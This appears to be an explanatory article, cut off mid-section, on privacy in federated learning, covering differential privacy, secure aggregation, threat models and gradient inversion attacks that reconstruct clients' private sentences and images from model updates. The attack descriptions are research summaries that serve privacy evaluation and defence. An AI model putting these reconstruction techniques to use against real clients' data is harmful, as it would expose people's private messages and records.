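# What the adversary is assumed to know in privacy guarantees for federated learning

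## Who can see what in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without pooling it. Clients can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into an improved model and sends that model out for the next round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced and named the method. Google later used it to train features of Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple used it to train speech recognition for Siri, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). *Federated Learning Privacy* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server typically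 picks 100 to 1,000 clients per round when they are phones, and five to ten when they are hospitals or data centres.

Raw data stay with the client, but the client's update is computed from those data, and an attacker can sometimes recover data from it. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that clients must place some trust in the server, and gave a simple example. Suppose a language model treats a text as a bag of words, with separate weights for each word. The gradient that a phone computes from its owner's messages is then non-zero only for words the owner typed, so anyone who sees the gradient can tell which words those were. The two main defenses, which engineers often combine, are adding random noise and hiding individual updates inside a sum. How well each one protects clients depends on who the attacker is.

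### One round, step by step

A private round of training goes like this:

1. The server picks a set of clients and sends each the current model, a long vector of weights wₜ.
2. Each client trains on its own data and computes an update Δ, a vector with one entry per weight.
3. The client clips the update. It multiplies Δ by min(1, C/‖Δ‖), where ‖Δ‖ is the update's length and C is the clipping bound. An update shorter than C stays as it is; a longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
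4. The clipped updates go into a sum, and every entry of the sum receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ. The number σ is the noise multiplier, and the result is the noisy aggregate.
5. The server divides by the number of clients, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) added clipping and noise to plain federated learning. Clipping has to come first because otherwise a single client could change the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise could hide the change. Lowering the clipping bound C reduces the noise needed but distorts the updates more.

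Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, trained a next-word model for British English with at least 6,500 phones per round and σ = 7, and found that C = 5 worked. With these values, one draw of noise has a standard deviation of 35 in every entry, while a phone's whole update has length at most 5. (Their algorithm, DP-FTRL, correlates the noise across rounds, so 35 is the scale of a draw and not exactly the noise of one round.) Dividing by 6,500 reduces the noise to about 0.005 per entry. The model still learns because thousands of updates point in similar directions, unlike the noise.

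Step 2 comes in two versions. In FedSGD, client k computes one gradient gₖ, the average slope of the model's error over its own data, and sends it. The server then takes the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

where η is the learning rate, nₖ the number of examples on client k and n the total. In FedAvg the client takes many such steps itself, on small batches of its data, and sends only where it ended up. A phone with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 steps before it sends anything. The reason was bandwidth: McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with FedSGD.

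A FedSGD gradient is computed directly from the client's data at a model the server knows, whereas a FedAvg update from that phone mixes 300 gradients, 299 of them taken at intermediate models that never left the phone. This makes the FedAvg update harder for an attacker to invert, but it gives no formal guarantee. If the client takes a single step on all its data, the update is just −ηgₖ, and the server can recover the gradient by dividing by −η. The privacy proofs hold for either message as long as its norm is at most C. FedAvg helps the proofs because it takes fewer rounds, which leaves fewer noisy aggregates for an adversary to collect.

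### What attackers want and what differential privacy bounds

The literature focuses mainly on two kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record, or a given person's data, was in the training set. If every patient in the training set has the same disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the data themselves, such as a photograph or a sentence. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites an attack that recovers images pixel by pixel and text token by token from a small part of a single client's model. An attacker who can reconstruct a record also learns that it was in the training set, which is one reason the standard guarantee is about membership.

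That guarantee is differential privacy. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's contribution, so the formula limits how much that person's presence can change the probability of anything an observer might see. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output reveals nothing about whether the person took part. At ε = 1, the person's presence makes no outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that Google launched more than thirty Gboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Those two values of ε correspond to factors of about 2.7 and roughly 880,000, and the larger factor rules out very little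 as a formal guarantee.

The differential privacy formula accounts for an adversary only implicitly. Its "output" has to include everything the adversary sees, and its inequality must hold for every possible version of the rest of the dataset, so the guarantee also holds against an adversary who knows the rest. McMahan and colleagues describe this as protection irrespective of any auxiliary information. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) explicitly treats the holder of such information as a worst-case adversary.

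A privacy guarantee depends heavily on what counts as one person's contribution. Record-level protection treats two datasets as neighbours when they differ in one training example. Client-level protection, which most papers call user-level, treats them as neighbours when they differ in everything one client holds. In a keyboard model each typed word is an example, so a single user may supply thousands, and a password typed fifty times appears in fifty examples, of which record-level protection hides only one. A standard argument extends record-level protection to groups of records, but it multiplies ε by the size of the group, so with δ = 0, ε = 0.1 for one record becomes ε = 100 for a thousand. This is why McMahan and colleagues clipped each user's whole update, whereas record-level training clips the gradient of each example.

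When the clients are hospitals, record-level protection may well be preferable to client-level protection. Client-level protection would hide whether a hospital took part at all, but a patient needs something closer to record-level protection, provided that each patient contributes one record. Client-level protection would also add too much noise. With five hospitals and σ = 1, the noise in each entry has standard deviation C, while the entire sum has length at most 5C, so in a model with millions of weights the noise would overwhelm the sum.

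Some papers also define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing one person, while others define them by replacing one. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) notes that moving from the first convention to the second doubles ε, so two papers can report different values of ε for the same protection.

### Whoever adds the noise decides who sees a noisy view

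Step 4 didn't specify who sums the updates and who adds the noise. In the simplest setup, the server does both. It receives every clipped update in the clear and without noise, adds them up, then adds noise and releases the result, which is all that outsiders see.

At the other extreme, each client adds the full amount of noise to its own update before sending it. Nobody has to trust the server, but the noise accumulates when the updates are summed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey, lists deployments of this local model, including a spam classifier at Snap that involved up to a billion reports.

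Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no single update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) does this with masks that cancel when the updates are added. Say Ana, Ben and Cleo hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which the first person adds to their own number and the second subtracts. Ana and Ben agree on 31, Ana and Cleo on 58, and Ben and Cleo on 12. The server receives 93 from Ana, 88 from Ben and 32 from Cleo. Each looks random on its own, but together they make 213, which wraps round to 13, the true sum.

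When a client drops out, its partners' masks no longer fully cancel. The clients therefore share encrypted pieces of their secrets with one another, so that those remaining can help the server remove the leftover masks. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. In the keyboard case, the server then learns that at least one person typed a certain word, but not who. However, the server still learns the exact sum, which can reveal a lot.

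Clients can protect the sum as well by each adding a small share of the noise before masking. The variances of independent noise add, so if n clients each add noise with standard deviation Cσ/√n, the total noise has standard deviation Cσ. The table gives the per-entry standard deviations for the Gboard figures above (C = 5, σ = 7, 6,500 clients).

| Who adds the noise | What the server sees | Noise from each client | Noise in the sum |
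|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted server | Every clipped update, exact | None | 35 |
| The server, after secure aggregation | The exact sum | None | 35 |
| The clients, in shares, under secure aggregation | The noisy sum | 0.43 | 35 |
| Each client, in full | Every update, each one noisy | 35 | About 2,800 |

As Kairouz and colleagues point out, the noise shares in the third row are far too small to hide anything on their own. They protect clients only if the cryptography holds and enough clients add their share. If a third of the clients don't add theirs, the noise in the sum drops from 35 to about 29.

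This third arrangement has worked less well in practice than in theory. Google used it for the model that selects text on Android phones, but Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. Tighter privacy accounting would have required the server to sample phones at random, but phones come online when they happen to be charging. The Gboard models with the ε values quoted earlier relied on the server to add the noise honestly. Xu and colleagues also used secure aggregation for two of their models, which places those two in the second row.

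By 2026 Google had again changed where the noise is added. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server's processor that can prove what program it is running and whose memory the operator cannot read. That program trains the model and adds the noise, and only noisy results come out. The operator can still see which uploads enter each round, but not what is in them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) had argued strongly against sending raw examples to such hardware, because if the seal fails the attacker gets the data and not merely gradients. This kind of hardware has known weaknesses, including side channels such as timing and memory access.

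### The possible adversaries

The survey sorts adversaries by the point at which they gain access. With the network added, the list looks like this.

| Adversary | Observes | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Traffic between clients and server, usually encrypted | Nothing |
| Passive server | Whatever the clients send (see the table above), every model, and who takes part | Nothing |
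| Malicious server | The same, plus whatever its interference brings out | The models it sends, the choice of clients, the noise it should add |
| Fellow client | The model in rounds it joins, and its own data and update | Its own update, if it is malicious |
| User of the final model | The finished weights, or only the model's answers | Nothing in training |

A network eavesdropper, such as the compromised router or internet provider that *MedHE* (2025) considers, is the weakest of these adversaries. Encryption leaves it with little besides the size and timing of messages, so Liu and colleagues concentrate on insiders. The eavesdropper in the privacy literature is stronger and sees the noisy aggregate of every round. This doesn't require breaking encryption. The model changes between rounds by exactly the noisy aggregate, rescaled, so anyone who holds two consecutive models can recover that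 change by subtracting one from the other.

Clients are natural candidates for the adversary because they receive models, but a single phone sees very little of the sequence. In one English-language Gboard run that Daly and colleagues analyse, no phone took part in more than eight of the first 5,000 rounds, and any two of a phone's turns were at least 561 rounds apart. Subtracting one model it received from another would therefore give only the combined effect of hundreds of aggregates. To follow every round, an adversary would need a great many phones or a leak at the server. In a group of a few hospitals, however, each may join every round and can also subtract its own update from the total. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) considers this threat even under a fully trusted server. Its curious clients follow the rules but train a generative network to imitate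 the other participants' data.

A passive server, often called honest-but-curious, follows the agreed protocol and studies whatever it receives. The term covers intruders as well as the company running the server. Daly and colleagues describe an intruder who can copy and process everything the server receives but cannot deploy new code. A passive server also knows which clients are taking part, because it picks them. A malicious server can also send doctored models or fill a round with fake clients, which undermines secure aggregation as well.

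Users of the final model see the least of the training and are by far the largest group, since a keyboard model may end up on hundreds of millions of phones. Some can only query the model, while someone who breaks into the device can read all the weights. Engineers at the company may see several versions of a model from several training runs, which gives them more access than users but less than the server.

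An ε therefore applies only to a particular adversary's view. When a trusted server adds the noise, the guarantee protects against fellow clients, eavesdroppers and users of the final model, but not against the server. Adversaries can also combine their views. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) allows the server to collude with clients as long as at least two clients stay honest. If only one were honest, the colluders could subtract their own updates from the sum and recover that client's update. If the sum included noise, they would get the update plus the noise, which would put them in the position of the worst-case adversary.

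## What can be recovered from summed updates without noise?

Secure aggregation gives the server the exact sum of the clients' updates. Summing blends many clients' data into one vector, but this does not always protect the data from gradient inversion, a family of attacks that reconstruct training data from gradients. Earlier gradient inversion attacks on text failed on large sums, but in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered sentences word for word from sums over several clients.

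### From a gradient back to its input

The classic method, which Zhu, Liu and Han introduced in 2019, is to guess an input and keep adjusting it. The attacker knows the model and can therefore compute the gradient that any input would produce. Starting from a random image x̂, the attacker changes its pixels step by step to reduce

‖∇L(x̂) − g‖²

where g is the observed gradient and L is the model's training loss. When the two gradients match, x̂ often looks much like the private image. Later versions compare only the directions of the gradients and penalise jagged pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth. The attacker need not be the server: Wilson, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, showed that a client who follows the protocol can invert gradients to reconstruct other clients' images.

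This method is harder to apply to text because words can't be adjusted gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. But a language model has a finite vocabulary, so an attacker can test every entry in it.

The easiest test is to check which rows of the embedding matrix are non-zero in the summed update. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a row in this matrix. Each row is a vector of length d, the model's hidden dimension. If a token doesn't occur in a client's input, its row gets no gradient from that input, so the non-zero rows show which tokens the clients used. This is the same leak as in the bag-of-words example from 2016. Summing doesn't stop it, because a row that is non-zero for one client almost always stays non-zero in the total. The test doesn't work directly on GPT-2, Gemma and many other small models, because they use the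 same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, and prediction gives nearly every row a gradient.

*DAGER* (2024) introduced a test that works without the embedding rows. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, multiplies each token's vector x by a weight matrix W. The gradient of W is a sum with one term per token:

G = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + x_bᵀδ_b

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch and δᵢ is the error signal that flows back to the layer's output at token i. Each column of G is a weighted sum of the vectors x₁ to x_b, so it lies in the span of the client's token vectors. The attacker goes through the vocabulary and keeps the tokens whose vectors lie in that span.

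Suppose the vectors have three entries, with cat = (1, 0, 2), sat = (0, 1, 1) and dog = (2, 1, 0). If the client's text contains only "cat" and "sat", every column of G has the form (p, q, 2p + q). The vector for "dog" doesn't fit this form, because p = 2 and q = 1 would require a third entry of 5, not 0. The attacker can therefore rule "dog" out.

This gives a set of tokens without their order. To find the order, the attacker repeats the check at the second attention layer, where a token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. In models that process text from left to right, the attacker can start with a first token, try each recovered token as the next one, keep the prefixes that pass, and repeat until the sentence ends. With a batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens, the first check narrowed GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the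 second check left exactly the 32 correct ones.

### The token limit

The span check stops working once the batch holds too many tokens. If the client's text in the example also includes "mat" = (1, 1, 0), the columns of G span all three dimensions, so "dog" passes, along with every other word. In general, b independent vectors span the whole space once b reaches d. The gradient may still contain plenty of information at that point, but every token passes this test.

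In the *DAGER* experiments, text recovery drops abruptly as the batch grows, but larger models leak more to this attack. With GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the attack on short film reviews scored 98.0 out of 100 for word overlap (ROUGE-1) with 32 reviews in the batch, 2.8 with 64 and zero with 128. With LLaMA-2 7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, it still scored 99.7 with 128 reviews.

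Those batches came from a single client. In a sum, all the clients' tokens count towards the limit, so four clients, each with 32 sentences of 16 tokens, contribute 2,048 tokens, well beyond what the check can handle on GPT-2. On this evidence, summing looked like a decent defence for text.

### Subtracting one sentence at a time

The attacker in the work of Shrikanth and colleagues is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. It holds the model θₜ from the start of the round and θₜ₊₁ from the end, and it knows the learning rate η and the number of clients c. If every client sends a plain gradient and the server averages them, the average is G = (θₜ − θₜ₊₁)/η. The attacker then removes its own gradient:

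R = (cG − g_own)/(c − 1)

R is the average gradient of everyone else. A server behind secure aggregation gets the same kind of sum without subtracting anything, so the results also matter for servers. They matter less for a single phone, which is unlikely to receive two consecutive models.

From R, the attack runs in a loop:

1. The attacker lists the tokens with non-zero embedding rows.
2. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens, one token at a time. The output layer's gradient guides the search, because its row for "Monday", say, contains the model's internal state after each piece of text that "Monday" followed. The attacker favours next tokens whose rows point in the same direction as the state of the sentence so far, with a small bonus for fluent English.
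3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and compares it with R, token by token. If the sentence was really in the training data, its gradient should be present in R at one consistent scale. A candidate passes if at least three of its tokens agree on that scale and one of them is near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of all the sentences that have passed, and starts again on what is left.

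Step 4 helps because sentences share words. Suppose two private emails contain the word "budget". The row for "budget" adds up contributions from both, so it matches neither candidate on its own. If the attacker recovers one email through its other words and subtracts it, the row holds only the other email's contribution and can help confirm it. This suggests that sentences with unusual words, such as names, should tend to be recovered first, although Shrikanth and colleagues don't test that.

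The attack avoids the token limit by using a different layer. It targets models with a parallel-residual design, in which the first feed-forward layer doesn't use the first attention layer's output. The feed-forward layer's activity at each position therefore depends only on the token there. An attacker can compute this activity for every token in advance, then solve a system of linear equations for the total error signal at each token's occurrences. Step 3 compares candidates with these signals as well as with the embedding rows. The equations have a unique solution only if the number of distinct tokens does not exceed the layer's width. This condition is much looser than the token limit because the layer is wider than the hidden dimension (typically four times as wide) and each repeated token counts only once.

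### How much comes out

Shrikanth and colleagues attacked Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, which have hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096. The private texts were film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, emails from the energy company Enron and medical papers from PubMed. The sums contained between 256 and 65,536 tokens.

The most detailed test used Pythia-160M and four clients, each with 32 review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The 128 sentences together had about 2.7 times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly. Seven more passes, each after another round of subtraction, raised the total to 100, and every sentence the attack accepted was correct. The attack also recovered 123 of 128 Enron sentences and 117 of 128 PubMed sentences from sums of the same size. The Enron sentences included phone numbers, a street address and a mention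 of a doctor's visit.

The attack's headline result is 80.2% of sentences recovered at four times the hidden dimension. Among the listed configurations, only GPT-J-6B, with 1,024 sentences from 16 clients, has exactly that ratio. The attack needs little hardware, since a single A100 graphics processor took 11 to 19 minutes for 64 sentences.

The attack recovers fewer sentences as more are included in the sum. With 512 sentences of up to 16 tokens, the attack on Pythia-160M recovered 42 of the film-review sentences, 48 of the Enron ones and 76 of the PubMed ones. The number approaches zero in still larger sums. Recovery seems to depend on the total number of sentences rather than the number of clients. With 512 shorter sentences, the attack recovered 43.2% when 64 clients held eight each and 40.8% when four clients held 128 each.

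So summing gives some practical protection if the sum is large enough. A round of Gboard training with 6,500 phones would contain 104,000 tokens even if each phone contributed just one 16-token sentence, which is more than the largest sum in these tests. A handful of hospitals fine-tuning a large model are closer to the conditions where the attack works, though a real hospital may well train on more than 64 sentences per round. Even a large sum doesn't guarantee protection for a particular client, because that depends on how well the other clients' updates mask its own.

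The attack also works less well on long texts. With 32 Enron sentences, recovery stayed at 100% for lengths of up to 48 tokens and then fell sharply at 96. Precision, the share of accepted sentences that are genuine, was 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96. The paper's claim of 100% precision therefore doesn't hold at these lengths, and the attacker can't be sure that a recovered sentence is real.

Model design also limits the attack. Most current language models run attention and the feed-forward layer one after the other, so the method based on linear equations fails. Against GPT-2, which has this design and uses a single embedding table for input and output, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences over all the tests, of which 38 were exact. It found none in sums of 8,192 tokens. Against Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 short sentences in a sum of only 256 tokens. Whether someone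 can adapt the full attack to such models is an open question.

### Noise, clipping and why a failed attack gives no ε

Shrikanth and colleagues also tried two standard defences on the 128-sentence test. Clipping made no difference, and the attack still recovered 100 sentences. They state no clipping bound and describe clipping as rescaling the aggregate, which doesn't help because step 3 fits the scale anyway. Clipping each client's update separately would probably fail too. Different clients' sentences would then appear at different scales, but the attacker fits a scale for each sentence.

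Gaussian noise had the opposite effect. Every non-zero level tested cut exact recovery from 100 sentences to zero. The noise levels appear only on a chart axis, without a noise multiplier or an ε.

An ε limits what any attack can achieve, but this experiment measured only one fragile attack, so its result is not evidence of differential privacy. Step 1 relies on rows that are exactly zero, so noise of any size would ruin the list by making every row non-zero. An attacker who expected noise could look for unusually large rows instead. Calculating an ε also requires a clipping bound to compare the noise with. The experiment counted only perfect reconstructions, whereas an ε concerns the much easier task of checking whether a sentence the attacker already has was in the training data.

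*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading a failed attack can be. It starts from the same span as *DAGER* but replaces the pass-or-fail test with a measure of distance. The attacker adjusts a guessed token vector until it lies as close as possible to the spans from 15 layers at once, then picks the nearest real token. Slight errors in the spans therefore matter less. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tested noise on another attack, which ranks tokens by several signals. The table gives word overlap (ROUGE-1, out of 100) for a single private text. The first two columns of scores are for Gemma-3-4B and the last is for GPT-2.

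| Standard deviation of the noise in each entry | *DAGER* | Kalikman and colleagues | Li and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | – |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 78.1 |
| 0.00005 | 0 | 95.9 | 55.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 26.7 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | – |

Anyone who had tested only the oldest of these attacks would have concluded that noise of 0.00001 was enough. In fact almost the whole text was still recoverable. Even rounding the gradients to a 16-bit format reduced the older attack to zero in Kalikman and colleagues' tests, while theirs dropped only from 99.1 to 94.5, and nobody would call rounding a privacy guarantee. (The original experiments with the older attack reported scores above 99 on models in 16-bit precision, so its failure here may depend on the number format or on how one sets its thresholds.)

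These amounts of noise are tiny by the standards of differential privacy. If the clipping bound were 1, a standard deviation of 0.001 would correspond to a noise multiplier of 0.001, compared with 7 for the British English Gboard model. Larger batches make the noise more effective. With eight texts in the batch, the score of Kalikman and colleagues' attack fell to 27.8 with noise of 0.0001 and 19.4 with noise of 0.001. They also found that fine-tuning Gemma still worked about as well with noise of up to 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they ran the attack. Engineers could therefore add more noise than these attacks have been tested against, though they wouldn't know from that alone what ε they had achieved.

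### Several local steps

All the algebra so far assumes that a client sends one gradient. A FedAvg update combines many:

w₀ − w_T = η (g(w₀) + g(w₁) + … + g(w_{T−1}))

where g(w) is the gradient of the client's loss at weights w, and the server sees only w₀ and w_T. An attacker who treats the whole update as one gradient at w₀ is trying to match the wrong thing, and the mismatch grows with the number of steps T.

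Earlier attacks on FedAvg looked for a single point between w₀ and w_T whose gradient resembles the whole update. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, note that such a point need not exist, because the update points in the direction of the average gradient along the path, and an average of vectors need not be parallel to any of them. Their attacker therefore guesses a curved path between the two known endpoints, computes the gradient at seven points along it and takes a weighted average. The attacker then adjusts the dummy images and the path together until this average points the same way as the real update.

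They tested this on small colour photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset and scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is measured in decibels, with 10 extra points meaning a tenth of the squared pixel error. After 250 local steps, their attack reached 23.2 decibels, against 20.3 for the best single-point method and 12.3 for a 2020 method that treats the update as one gradient. Its squared error was roughly a twelfth of the 2020 method's. The attack scored 26.5 after 100 steps, so extra steps make the images worse. But the images are still recognisably similar to the originals after 250 steps, which is close to the 300 in the earlier phone example. However, the networks were very small, and the server saw one client's update on its own.

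For text, the number of local steps has made little difference to recovery. In *DAGER*, a client passed ten times over 16 film reviews in batches of four, for a total of 40 steps, and the attack still scored 95.4 for word overlap. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered this to 84.2. The reason may be that the extra steps reuse the same sentences, so they add hardly any new directions to the span as long as the weights barely move, and a higher learning rate moves the weights further. Li and Li got very similar results with the same set-up. When updates were summed over several clients, Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in recovery across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps.

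A change on the server's side disrupted the attack more. When the server used FedAdam, which divides each entry of the aggregate by a running estimate of its size, they recovered no sentences. In the first round, this division leaves little more than the sign of each entry, so the attacker loses the relative sizes that step 3 depends on. They acknowledge that an attack that took FedAdam into account might still succeed.

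### Why reports of success conflict

Li and Li, like Shrikanth and colleagues, describe recovering text from "aggregated" gradients. Their methods are related, but the two papers mean different things by "aggregated". Li and Li's attacker is a server that sees one client's gradient, averaged over that client's own batch. Their method generates candidate sentences, picks the one whose gradient best explains the observed total, refits and subtracts, and repeats until it has as many sentences as the batch contained. On batches of eight long film reviews with GPT-J-6B, it scored 88.4 for word overlap, compared with 69.3 for *DAGER*.

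When Shrikanth and colleagues ran both of these attacks on their own sums, neither recovered any sentence exactly, even below the token limit. This is partly because they count a reconstruction as a failure even if it is perfect except for the last token. The span check can't find that token because the model predicts it but never takes it as input. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to rebuild Li and Li's attack from its description because they didn't have access to its code.

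Overlap scores can be too generous. In one of Li and Li's examples, a reviewer who "cannot stay indifferent" to a director's films becomes one who "cannot stay different" to them, which loses the meaning even though nearly every word is right. Exact matching can be too strict, because a reconstruction with several mistakes could still give away a name or a diagnosis. Some of Li and Li's figures appear under one overlap measure in the main text and another in the appendix, so it is safest to compare only the scores for single words.

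The table sets some of the results without noise side by side.

| Source | Whose data the gradient covers | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | One client, 128 short reviews (LLaMA-2 7B) | Word overlap | 99.7 out of 100 |
| Li and Li | One client, 8 long reviews (GPT-J-6B) | Word overlap | 88.4 out of 100 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | One client, 8 passages of 16 tokens (Gemma-3-4B) | Word overlap | 92.2 out of 100 |
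| Shrikanth and colleagues | 16 clients, 1,024 sentences (GPT-J-6B) | Sentences with every token right | Up to 80.2% |

Researchers disagree about whether these attacks work outside the laboratory. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) compared leading attacks in a real federated environment and found that none could effectively breach client data, even without defences. Most of them had been built for a single gradient step. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reported high-fidelity reconstructions under a test protocol based on industry practice and a review of the literature. The two findings are compatible, since the attacks available in 2024 could fail in realistic conditions while a better one succeeded in 2025. The noise experiments also show that a better attack can succeed where earlier ones failed.

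The attacker's prior knowledge also varies. Kalikman and colleagues assume the attacker knows the number of texts and the length of each. Ghosh and Bhattacharya recover the image labels first and then hold them fixed. Some researchers assume the server can send a doctored model, which makes recovery much easier.

How much the server can recover also depends on how much of the model the clients train. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) studied a sketch-recognition network in which clients update only the final layer, about 1.3% of the weights. From one client's update on five sketches, the server could recover all the labels, but only after careful tuning. The reconstructed drawings looked like typical members of their class rather than the private originals, and scored 0.13 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. A frozen network had condensed each sketch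 to 1,280 numbers before it reached the trained layer, so much of the detail never entered the gradient.

Perifanis and Pavlidis then had the server estimate how many sketches of each class were in a sum. Its accuracy fell from 87.5% with one client to 75% with five or ten. A server that ignored the update and assumed equal numbers of each class would have scored 80%, more than the server scored with five or ten clients.

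## How much does knowing everyone else's contribution add?

Perifanis and Pavlidis's server guessed less accurately when the sum covered more clients. Other clients' updates can therefore hide a client's own, but only from an attacker who doesn't know those other updates. Differential privacy proofs assume that the attacker knows them. When the noise is Gaussian, a fairly short calculation shows how much that knowledge helps the attacker.

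### Two adversaries and one subtraction

Ertan and van Dijk define both adversaries for ordinary training on a central dataset, where each round uses a batch S of records. Both adversaries see the noisy average of every round,

G̃ = (1/|S|) (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + noise),

where |S| is the number of records in the batch, ḡᵢ is the clipped gradient of record i, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation Cσ in every entry. What they call the practical adversary sees nothing else. This is the eavesdropper of the earlier sections. The worst-case adversary also knows, for every round, the batch size |S| and the sum K of all the clipped gradients except the target's.

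The adversary tries to distinguish two datasets of equal size that differ only in the target's record, which is real in one and a "ghost" with zero gradient in the other. This convention, called zero-out adjacency, keeps the batch size the same in both cases, so the size doesn't reveal whether the target's record is real. The two gradient sums differ by one clipped gradient, which has length at most C. Under the replacement convention mentioned earlier, they could differ by up to 2C, so the same protection would need twice the noise.

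The worst-case adversary multiplies the average by the batch size and subtracts what it knows:

Z = |S| G̃ − K

The contributions of all the other records cancel, so Z is the target's clipped gradient v plus noise if the target was present, and only noise if the target was absent.

Suppose a model has a single weight, with C = 1, σ = 0.3 and a batch of five. The published average is 0.46, so the total is 5 × 0.46 = 2.3. An adversary who knows that the other four contributions add up to 1.7 gets Z = 2.3 − 1.7 = 0.6. If the target would have contributed 1, this result is about three times as likely with the target present as absent. An eavesdropper who knows only that the others usually add up to 1.5, give or take 1, gets 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8. That result is only about 1.3 times as likely with the target present, because the others' sum could easily have been higher than usual.

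A real model has millions of weights, so Z is a long vector, but only its component along v matters. The noise is equally strong in every direction and independent between perpendicular ones, so the rest of Z carries no information about the target. The adversary can compute v because it knows the current model and the record it is testing for. It measures how far Z extends along v and divides by C. In the worst case v has the full length C, and the result is a draw from N(0, σ²) if the target was absent or from N(1, σ²) if the target was present. Dividing by σ leaves the choice between

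N(0, 1) and N(1/σ, 1).

This assumes that the adversary knows which round used the target's record. An adversary that doesn't know the round has to look for one shifted number among many. Ertan and van Dijk's theorem on minimum noise covers that case.

### False positives against false negatives

An attacker who must answer "present" or "absent" can make two kinds of mistake, answering "present" when the target was absent (a false positive) or "absent" when the target was present (a false negative). If the attacker has only a single number to use, the best rule is to answer "present" whenever that number exceeds some threshold t. Raising t reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

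The trade-off curve f(α) gives the lowest false negative rate that any attacker can achieve with a false positive rate of α. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built a version of differential privacy on such curves. For the choice between N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1), the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the false negative rate is Φ(t − μ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Eliminating t gives

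f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

The number μ is the strength of the signal, and for the worst-case adversary it is 1/σ. Pure guessing gives the straight line 1 − α. The vertical gap between that line and the curve is the attacker's advantage, meaning the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The gap is widest when the threshold lies halfway between the two means. Both error rates are then Φ(−μ/2), so the best advantage is

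2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

Ertan and van Dijk measure the same gap perpendicular to the line and call this distance the separation. It equals the advantage divided by √2.

Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private, since at 3 the attacker can keep both error rates at about 0.07. For a single known round, these values correspond to noise multipliers of 2, 1 and 0.33. With a noise multiplier of σ = 7, μ is only 0.14 and the attacker's best advantage is below 0.06.

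The curve also converts exactly into the more familiar ε and δ. A mechanism with strength μ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every ε ≥ 0 with

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

With σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for instance, one round gives ε of about 4.4. When ε = 0, the formula gives a δ equal to the best advantage.

### From records to clients

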